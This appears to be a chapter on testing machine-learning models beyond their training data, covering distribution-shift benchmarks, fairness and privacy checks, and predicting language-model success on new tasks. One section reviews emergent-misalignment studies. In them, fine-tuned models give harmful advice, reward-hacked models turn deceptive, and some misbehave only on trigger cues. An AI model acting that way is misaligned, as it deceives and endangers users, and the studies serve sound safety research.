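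In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then sampled 10,000 of the photographs that passed. The accuracy of the model that did best on the original test set fell from 82.9 percent there to 72.2 percent on the new one.

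Sampling error can't explain a drop of that size, because 10,000 images give an interval of at most about 1 point either way. Adaptation to the old photographs is also unlikely to explain it, because the later models had been tuned the most and should have lost the most, but the more accurate models lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Accuracy fell 11 points even though careful researchers were trying to reproduce the same data source, so hospital B should expect small choices about which images to include to affect its result too.

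Other test sets differ from ImageNet deliberately. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the following test sets in a comparison of methods for estimating accuracy without labels. Most of the methods worked on artificial corruptions but not on natural changes.

| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions of 19 kinds, each at five strengths | 50,000 images per version |
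| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by the same procedure | Three sets of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Other visual styles | 30,000 |
| ObjectNet | Other camera positions | 18,574 |
| ImageNet-A | Images chosen because they mislead classifiers | 7,500 |

### WILDS and what followed

Koh and colleagues built WILDS because most tests of this kind used artificial or unlikely changes, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. They worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten data sets with shifts that arise in real use, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras, satellite images from later years and program code from other projects. In one data set, a classifier has to label online comments as toxic or not. The comments are divided into groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion. A standard classifier labeled 92.2 percent of the comments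 correctly overall, but only 56.0 percent in the worst group.

WILDS includes only data sets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance, so its drops don't show how much a typical shift lowers performance. Koh and colleagues also list shifts that had little effect, including changes of location for software that recognizes objects seen from a car and changes of user for software that rates the sentiment of reviews. Hospital B therefore can't predict its own drop by averaging the drops in WILDS.

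WILDS was also meant to help researchers develop training methods that hold up better under shift, but results so far are discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already compared specialized methods with ordinary training on seven image data sets and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched or beat them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. On WILDS, the three specialized methods that Koh and colleagues tried mostly failed to beat ordinary training, and in 2025 Yu and colleagues still knew of no method with a significant advantage over it. A supplier's statement that it trained a classifier "for robustness" is therefore poor evidence without results from the new site.

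### A tumor classifier at a new hospital

The WILDS data set closest to hospital B's problem has about 456,000 small image patches from slides of lymph nodes, collected at five hospitals. The classifier must decide whether a patch contains tumor tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A standard classifier averaged 93.2 percent on held-out patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3 percent on patches from a hospital it had not seen.

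Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation. They also cite evidence, including a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, that a medical model can be less accurate at a new hospital because hospitals collect and process data differently.

Results vary widely around the average of 70.3 percent. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of model on the same slides. Among those with 95 percent accuracy on held-out patches, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The spread remained large even when they averaged each kind of model's accuracy over ten training runs. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread a good deal but didn't remove it. Held-out accuracy would therefore have given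 a hospital almost no idea which of these models would work.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that held-out accuracy was a much better guide on most of the shifts they studied. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and varied the settings, amount of data and length of training. They tested each model on held-out data and on data from a shifted source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line.

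For example, they trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a later reproduction of its test set. The line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the new accuracies. On satellite images from later years, where each model was scored on its worst region, it accounted for 98.4 percent. Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

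The line is straightest when both axes use the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. In symbols,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and a and b depend on the pair of data sources. The scale turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 97.7 percent into about 2. A gain from 84 to 97.7 percent therefore counts as much as one from 50 to 84 percent.

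Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its held-out score. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to ordinary percentages on ImageNet-V2. On that line, the new accuracy is 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, which predicts 71.8 percent for the model that originally scored 82.9 percent. The model actually scored 72.2 percent, so its effective robustness is 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error.

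Effective robustness helps researchers judge whether a training method improves performance on unfamiliar data beyond making the model better in general. Miller and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from other models on wildlife photographs, but the same line on satellite images. The measure can mislead a buyer. Hospital B's contract concerns accuracy, and a weak model can lie well above the line yet be less accurate than a strong model on the line.

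Hospital B also can't use the line to predict how accurate its classifier will be, because fitting the line requires scores at B for many models. At best, the line suggests that the better of two classifiers at hospital A will also be the better one at B. Even that depends on the shift producing a line, and the shift in the tumor slides did not. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can reverse. Wrong labels in the training data, together with input features that are irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to make models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on shifted data.

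### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut working

The regularity of the line is puzzling because models often learn shortcuts, or spurious cues, such as the mark from A's portable scanner. Relying on these cues raises held-out accuracy and should lower accuracy on data unlike the training data, so on many benchmarks the models with the highest held-out accuracy should do worst on such data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks show the line because their shifts don't change the spurious cues in a way that hurts accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one classifier uses only the shadows on the lung and is right 80 percent of the time at any hospital. Another uses only a mark on the image, which matches the diagnosis in 90 percent of cases at hospital A. The second classifier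 is more accurate at A, and also at a hospital where the mark matches in 85 percent of cases, so held-out accuracy looks like a good guide. But at a hospital where the mark matches in only 30 percent of cases, the second classifier is 50 points less accurate than the first. A benchmark made up of hospitals where the mark matches about as often as at A would show a line without revealing this failure.

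This affects how hospital B should interpret its own 91 percent. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a classifier that relies on posture could do well at B and then fail when B changes its practice. A random sample of B's current patients would not reveal this reliance. The hospital would need to test the classifier separately on ill patients who stood and healthy patients who lay down, and find enough of each to get a useful confidence interval.

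*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing benchmarks may already contain such failures. It introduces a method that searches a benchmark's shifted data for examples on which the line breaks down. The method found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted data, on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. Because the method looks for such examples, finding a handful would prove little, but a subset that covers half the data and whose images have something recognizable in common is much harder to dismiss. The line can therefore hold across a whole benchmark and still be a bad guide for a particular group of patients.

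### Models trained on much of the web

It's often unclear what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a general-purpose model, because its training data are vast and usually secret. The traditional method of testing a model on a class of object absent from training hardly applies, since few classes are absent from the web. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on familiar objects in unfamiliar circumstances, such as an object that is unrelated to the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form.

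They started from four public collections of everyday and street photographs. For each object in each photograph, they used two existing models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well the object's name matched the image. If the score was very low, or another object's name scored higher, they counted the pair as out-of-distribution (OOD). Pairs that met this test with both models went into a hard set. They then asked ten models that accept both images and text yes-or-no questions about the photographs, such as whether a picture contains a bus. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, was right 91.95 percent of the time on ordinary pairs and 65.13 percent on the hard set, where guessing gives 50 percent.

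These results show that two models can pick out questions that are difficult for many others, but they are weaker evidence that the questions are OOD. For models with public training data, Lin and colleagues report that similar pairs of images and names were rare in that data. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they infer that the questions are OOD from the drop in performance. That inference is close to circular, because a question can be hard for other reasons. For example, a bus almost hidden behind a tree is hard to spot however many such buses a model has trained on.

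Another approach is to grade images by how hard people find them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using results from people who had classified images under 65 kinds and strengths of distortion. For each, they measured how far people's accuracy fell below their accuracy on clear images, relative to how much people normally vary. At the hardest end of the scale, people did no better than chance, so we can learn little about a model from its failure there. This scale doesn't require knowledge of the training data, but it measures difficulty for humans, and an image can be easy for a person and still be unlike anything the model trained on.

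Models trained on web data also still rely on spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best image-and-text model in the study scored only 37.9 percent on questions built around such cues.

The law firm that wants lease summaries can largely avoid deciding what is OOD. Its contract specifies its own leases, so it can draw a random sample of them, have lawyers check the summaries and compute an interval, as hospital B does. The result holds for leases of that kind whether or not the training data included similar ones. Recent unpublished leases are the safest choice because the model can't have memorized them.

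### Guarantees within a stated distance

When a hospital has no labels, a mathematical guarantee might seem an attractive substitute. Miller and colleagues give the basic form of a known result, in which D is the training distribution, D′ is the new one and f is the model:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Given 94 percent at hospital A, the formula guarantees at least 90 percent at hospital B only if the distance is at most 0.04. Suppose that a fifth of A's images carry the portable scanner's mark and none of B's do (an invented proportion). That difference alone makes the distance at least 0.2, so the guaranteed minimum at B is at most 74 percent. The formula covers the worst case, so the guarantee is this low even if the mark doesn't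 affect the classifier.

Distributionally robust training tries to get more out of a guarantee by preparing the model for that worst case. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training distribution P. Robust training minimizes the highest average loss on any distribution Q within a chosen distance r:

minimize over f: max E_Q[L(f(X), Y)], over all Q with d(P, Q) ≤ r

If the maximum is low, the expected loss is low on every distribution within distance r, apart from error in estimating P from a finite sample. This guarantee doesn't cover distributions farther away, and showing that hospital B lies within r usually requires data from B. If r is set very large to be safe, the training prepares the model for patient populations that no hospital has. Yu and colleagues describe the method as over-pessimistic.

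A more practical version divides the training data into groups and minimizes the loss in the worst one. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 on images from A's fixed scanner and 0.6 on images from its portable one (again invented). The overall loss on any mix of the two can't exceed 0.6, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. If training reduces the higher of the two losses to 0.35, the limit falls to 0.35 as well. The limit doesn't apply to a hospital with a third kind of scanner.

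The WILDS results fit this reasoning. On the online comments, where the worst group was a minority of the training data, the group method raised accuracy in that group from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. On the tumor slides, the new hospital's data was not a mixture of the training hospitals' data, and the method averaged 68.4 percent accuracy there, compared with 70.3 percent for ordinary training.

Much larger gains are possible when a benchmark is built around a strong spurious cue. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a 49.5-point gain over ordinary training on CelebA, a collection of portraits. In a common version of the test, most blond people in the training images are women, and the model must then recognize hair color in blond men. The paper's method also uses a few unlabeled images from the new source. Hospital B could easily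 supply unlabeled X-rays, but a gain on portraits doesn't show how much the method would help detect pneumonia.

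## Testing properties the model was not trained for

Under hospital B's contract, the classifier's miss rate for women may exceed its miss rate for men by at most 5 percentage points. High overall accuracy is little evidence that the classifier meets this limit. Suppose half of B's patients are women and one woman in ten has pneumonia (invented proportions). Women with pneumonia then account for 5 percent of the images, so a classifier could miss all of them and still be 95 percent accurate.

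### Equal scores, different behavior

Training selects a model by its loss, so if many possible models have nearly the same loss, something else determines which one the developer gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. The paper shows that such models can differ a great deal in other ways.

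Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D, which is the growth rate. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2, so both fit the early counts equally well. But the full equations predict that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak if the illness lasts ten days, and about 5 percent if it lasts two. In D'Amour's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program started.

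Large neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's.

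The researchers then measured how each model associated gender with professions, which the training had not targeted. For many professions, they checked whether the model rated a sentence about, for example, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. A model's score on the similarity task poorly predicted how strongly it relied on gender.

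D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical models. They tested ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. Performance varied more between the classifiers on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that difference, and the researchers call those results exploratory.

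These models are all old, but the reasoning still applies to newer ones, because models with the same loss can still differ in other ways. For the same reason, a test result applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. If the supplier retrains the classifier on the same data and gets the same held-out score, hospital B still has to measure the miss rates again.

### From a property to a measurement

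To test such a property, the hospital first has to turn it into something a computer can calculate from the model's outputs, as B's contract already does for fairness.

Next, Hospital B has to choose the data. In a stratified test, the tester divides the data by some feature, such as sex, and compares the results. In a contrastive test, she changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, as D'Amour and colleagues did by replacing "man" with "woman". This is easy with text but hard with X-rays, because nobody can change a patient's sex and leave the rest of the image alone. Hospital B therefore needs a stratified test, and it should run the classifier with the cut-off it will use on patients.

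The conclusion should be no broader than the test. Shen gives the example of a model that does badly on a fairness task and concludes that it is unfair by that definition on the training distribution "and likely on other data". Extending the conclusion to other data needs a further assumption, so a bad result at hospital A would give hospital B good reason to suspect the model is unfair there too, but wouldn't measure how unfair it is at B.

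### The miss rates at hospital B

Suppose hospital B has 80 images that show pneumonia, 40 from women and 40 from men, and the classifier misses 8 of the women's images and 4 of the men's. Its miss rates are 20 percent for women and 10 percent for men, a difference of 10 points, which is twice what the contract allows.

The standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.1 × 0.9/40) ≈ 0.079

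or about 8 points. The 95 percent interval extends roughly twice that far on each side, from about −5 to 25 points. The true difference could therefore be well within the limit or far above it. If the classifier had caught just two more of the women, the measured difference would have been exactly 5 points, which is a pass. A classifier with 91 percent accuracy, just above its floor, may thus still break the contract, and this sample can't settle whether it does.

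More images would narrow the interval for the difference between the miss rates. With miss rates of 20 and 10 percent, narrowing it to 5 points on each side would take about 384 ill patients of each sex. If one woman in ten has pneumonia, radiologists would have to read about 3,840 women's X-rays to find that many. Searching the records for confirmed cases would take less work, but it could turn up too many very ill patients, who are probably easier to diagnose, and so make both miss rates look too low.

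### Two measures of fairness that disagree

Equal miss rates can conflict with demographic parity and also with another definition of fairness, which requires a positive result to be equally reliable in both groups. In this invented example, pneumonia is again twice as common among the men. The predictions miss the same share of cases in both groups, but their positive results are not equally reliable.

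| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 10 | 20 |
| Ill patients the classifier flags | 9 | 18 |
| Healthy patients the classifier flags | 9 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 50% | 69% |

The classifier misses a tenth of the ill patients and flags a tenth of the healthy ones in both groups. But a positive result is right for only half the women who get one, compared with more than two-thirds of the men. If p is the share of patients who are ill, m the miss rate and a the share of healthy patients the classifier flags, then

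share of positives that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

If m and a are the same in both groups but p differs, this share must differ too, unless the classifier flags no healthy patients or misses every ill one. The hospital could raise the cut-off for women until their positive results were as reliable as the men's, but the classifier would then usually miss more ill women.

Hospital B's choice makes sense if a radiologist checks every positive result, because a false alarm takes some of her time, while a missed patient may go home untreated. It would be a worse choice if a positive result led straight to treatment.

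### Privacy

A hospital might also want the classifier not to reveal whose X-rays it was trained on. Models often have a lower loss on their training examples than on new ones, so one common test is to run the classifier on some training images and some held-out images from hospital A and measure how well the loss separates the two groups. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the loss is no better than chance for identifying which patients were in the training data, while 0.9 would be a serious leak.

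This test is out-of-task but not out-of-distribution, because all the images come from hospital A. Hospital B can't run it without knowing which patients were in the training data, so it would have to ask the supplier for the result. Even a value of 0.5 applies only to this method of extracting information, and someone who wanted to identify patients would look for a better method. The value is also an average, so it could hide a few patients whose unusual X-rays the classifier has memorized.

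### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

A general-purpose language model has far more properties to test, and training it on one can change others that seem unrelated. Betley and colleagues (2025) found an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning.

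The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis, and others gave dangerous medical advice. The training examples contained nothing like this. To measure how often the model gave such answers, the researchers had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-intentioned it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

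Two controls made the result more convincing. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. In the original tests, a model fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either. This suggested that the security flaws mattered less than what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

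The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The lower figure is a better guide to how common the behavior was, though even the 48 questions were not a random sample of what people ask. A developer who tested the model only on code would not have found any misaligned answers.

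### How well the finding holds up

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that fine-tuning on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Correct advice in the same areas did not cause the effect. It also appeared in reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

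Evidence is less consistent for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), an independent replication, found that reward hacking increased misalignment on other tests. Misalignment increased less when the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

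Results for other models are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein again found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they fine-tuned on insecure code showed it with both random seeds. Three more showed it with only one seed, the kind of variation D'Amour and colleagues had found in BERT. Both models that showed the effect with both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that size matters.

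Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, saw no clear relation with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it is no surprise. For each behavior they calculated

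shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 60 to 80 percent is a shift of 0.5, half of the increase that was still possible. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, which had only 14 billion parameters. That model also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted at all.

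These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, while most of Domingues and colleagues' data sets were about other things. When Domingues and colleagues did fine-tune models on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions on average. Insecure code may be a weak cause of misalignment in smaller open models. Both studies used very few random seeds, so they give little evidence about how a particular model would turn out if someone trained it again.

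Mixing ordinary examples in with the bad ones also weakens the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18 percent.

### Problems with the measurements

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which language model did the scoring and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless examples. The misalignment rate was 5.9 percent after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5 percent after training on scatological answers. These rates aren't directly comparable with Betley's 6 percent, because the models and scoring were different. But they do show that a rate of a few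 percent can't be attributed to malicious training data without a control.

A single overall rate can also obscure which behaviors changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.2. The large differences were most often in deception. A company that cared only about deception could therefore choose the wrong model by comparing overall rates.

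Claims that the effect is easy to reverse also need care. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misaligned answers by fine-tuning the model on about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that alternated between training on bad and good financial advice and at first showed an equally quick recovery. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared when the lengths were made similar. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it shows how easily an irrelevant feature of the data can affect the measurement.

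### Why it might happen

Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from the text it first trains on. They suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, because such a character is more likely to write insecure code, and that the model then adopts the character's other behavior too. To test this, they split the model's internal activity into many features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

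*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Increasing a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers also searched for web documents connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and saw the behavior change, but the results don't prove that fine-tuning always works through the same features.

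Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment more to training for too long. The open models that became misaligned had developed an average of 93 percent of the coding skill before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping training early kept at least 90 percent of the skill and avoided misalignment in five of seven cases. These results could fit Wang's account if the malicious character only takes over late in training.

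Emergent misalignment also looks like a case of underspecification. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless could have the same loss on the training examples as one that is malicious in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the harmless kind by varying how fast the model learned at different stages. They found no strong example of a better-behaved model with similar or lower training loss. If such models exist, ordinary training may not easily produce them. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards, which could help testers decide which questions to ask.

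Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

### Misbehavior that needs a cue

A fine-tuned model can also pass the usual tests but misbehave when a request resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user said she was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

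The effect was larger with insecure code. When 20 percent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3 percent when the model was told to write its answer as Python code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior did not reliably remove the problem.

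These results also weaken one of the original controls. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational had seemed harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, trained this way when they added cues from the training prompts to the questions. The educational framing had apparently limited the misbehavior to certain contexts.

Suppose the law firm fine-tunes a language model on its own lease summaries, some of which contain careless mistakes. Testing the model on new leases would show whether it had learned to summarize them, but not whether its other behavior had changed. The firm should ask the model the same unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning, and score deception, harmful advice and general ability separately. It should also ask some of those questions in the format of a lease summary or during a conversation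 about a lease, because that is how its staff will use the model. If the firm can afford it, it should fine-tune a second copy of the original model on corrected summaries of the same leases, which would help show whether the mistakes caused any change.

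## Predicting whether a general-purpose model will succeed at a new task

Suppose the law firm has checked its language model's summaries of a random sample of leases, and they passed. A partner now wants the model to draft replies to tenants who dispute a service charge. The firm has no graded replies to test it on, and the developer probably has none either. Drafting these replies is out-of-task, like nearly everything else people do with a model trained to predict text.

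Writing a new test for every use soon becomes impractical. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a business owner who wants a language model to answer clients' emails but has no benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for that job. Having the firm's lawyers grade a few hundred replies would be the best evidence, but it is too expensive for a task that comes up ten times a year. For tasks like this, the firm needs a way to predict success from the model's results on other tasks.

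### Rating questions and models on the same scales

A benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on other tasks, partly because it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to separate these two influences. They rate each question's demands on 18 scales, then estimate how high a demand the model can meet on each.

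| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11) | Attention, understanding text, expressing ideas, forming concepts, finding relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modeling other minds, logic, quantities, space |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Other difficulties (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

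The last two scales account for common reasons a model's score may not reflect its ability. A model may answer a familiar question from memory, which makes it look more able than it is. It may also fail an exercise of ten easy sums because it had ten chances to make a mistake. The researchers also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75 percent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

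Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the top category is "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, so one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. The rule is loose. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, may be at level 4 for modeling other minds. By the rule, about one person in a thousand would pass that test, but most five-year-olds do. The levels are therefore better understood as ratings against a written description than as measured success rates.

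GPT-4o used those descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five human raters, though all five were researchers on the study.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers run it on the questions and take one scale at a time. For knowledge of natural sciences, they keep only the questions that don't demand more on any other scale, and calculate the share the model gets right at each level. They then fit a falling curve of this form:

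P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is one half. A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails half the time at level 4, so it can't be relied on at that level.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If k were 1 (an invented value), it would answer about 79 percent of questions correctly at level 3 and 33 percent at level 5. It actually answered 62 percent of the questions used for this curve correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many more level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3.

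### How well the scales predict success

The simplest way to predict success is to compare the model's ability ratings with the question's demand ratings. A model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on it, even if its other abilities are high. The comparison also shows the likely reason for the failure, which a probability alone wouldn't show.

For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest takes a question's 18 demands and its guessability, and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these forests with two predictors that work from the question's wording. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings), and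 the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to make the same prediction.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC for separating the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
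| Tasks absent from the predictor's training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from the predictor's training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The predictors are themselves trained models, so they can also learn shortcuts that fail outside their training data. The word-embedding predictor did worse than guessing on unfamiliar benchmarks, probably because it had learned which words went with success on the familiar ones. The predictor that used demand ratings did better, and its probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed success of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

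The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published version, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71 percent accurate for that model. That version also gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, but 0.83 and 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The firm should therefore expect less than 88 percent accuracy when its task is unlike anything in the collection.

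Predictions for newer models may be worse. The AUROC for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to a lack of variety in the collection, which leaves many combinations of demands uncovered. For strong models such as o1, they also cite a shortage of very hard questions. o1 answered 84 percent of the collection correctly, which left few failures to learn from. Today's stronger models would leave even fewer unless someone added harder questions.

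The questions in the collection are also more clear-cut than ordinary work, because each has an objectively correct answer. The researchers removed about 16 percent of the original questions because GPT-4o rated them as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and later removed about another 12 percent because two language models disagreed about whether an answer was right. A reply to an angry tenant would have been excluded. The firm could still rate the reply's demands, and might learn that it requires much more modeling of other minds than a lease summary does. But only about 300 questions in the collection test this ability well, so the firm would have only an uncertain estimate of an ability the reply depends on.

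### Training an assessor

Each of these predictors is an assessor, a model that predicts whether another model will succeed on a given item. To build one, an engineer runs the language model on questions with known answers, records which it gets right, and trains a classifier to predict the result from the question. The assessor can then screen new questions before the language model receives them.

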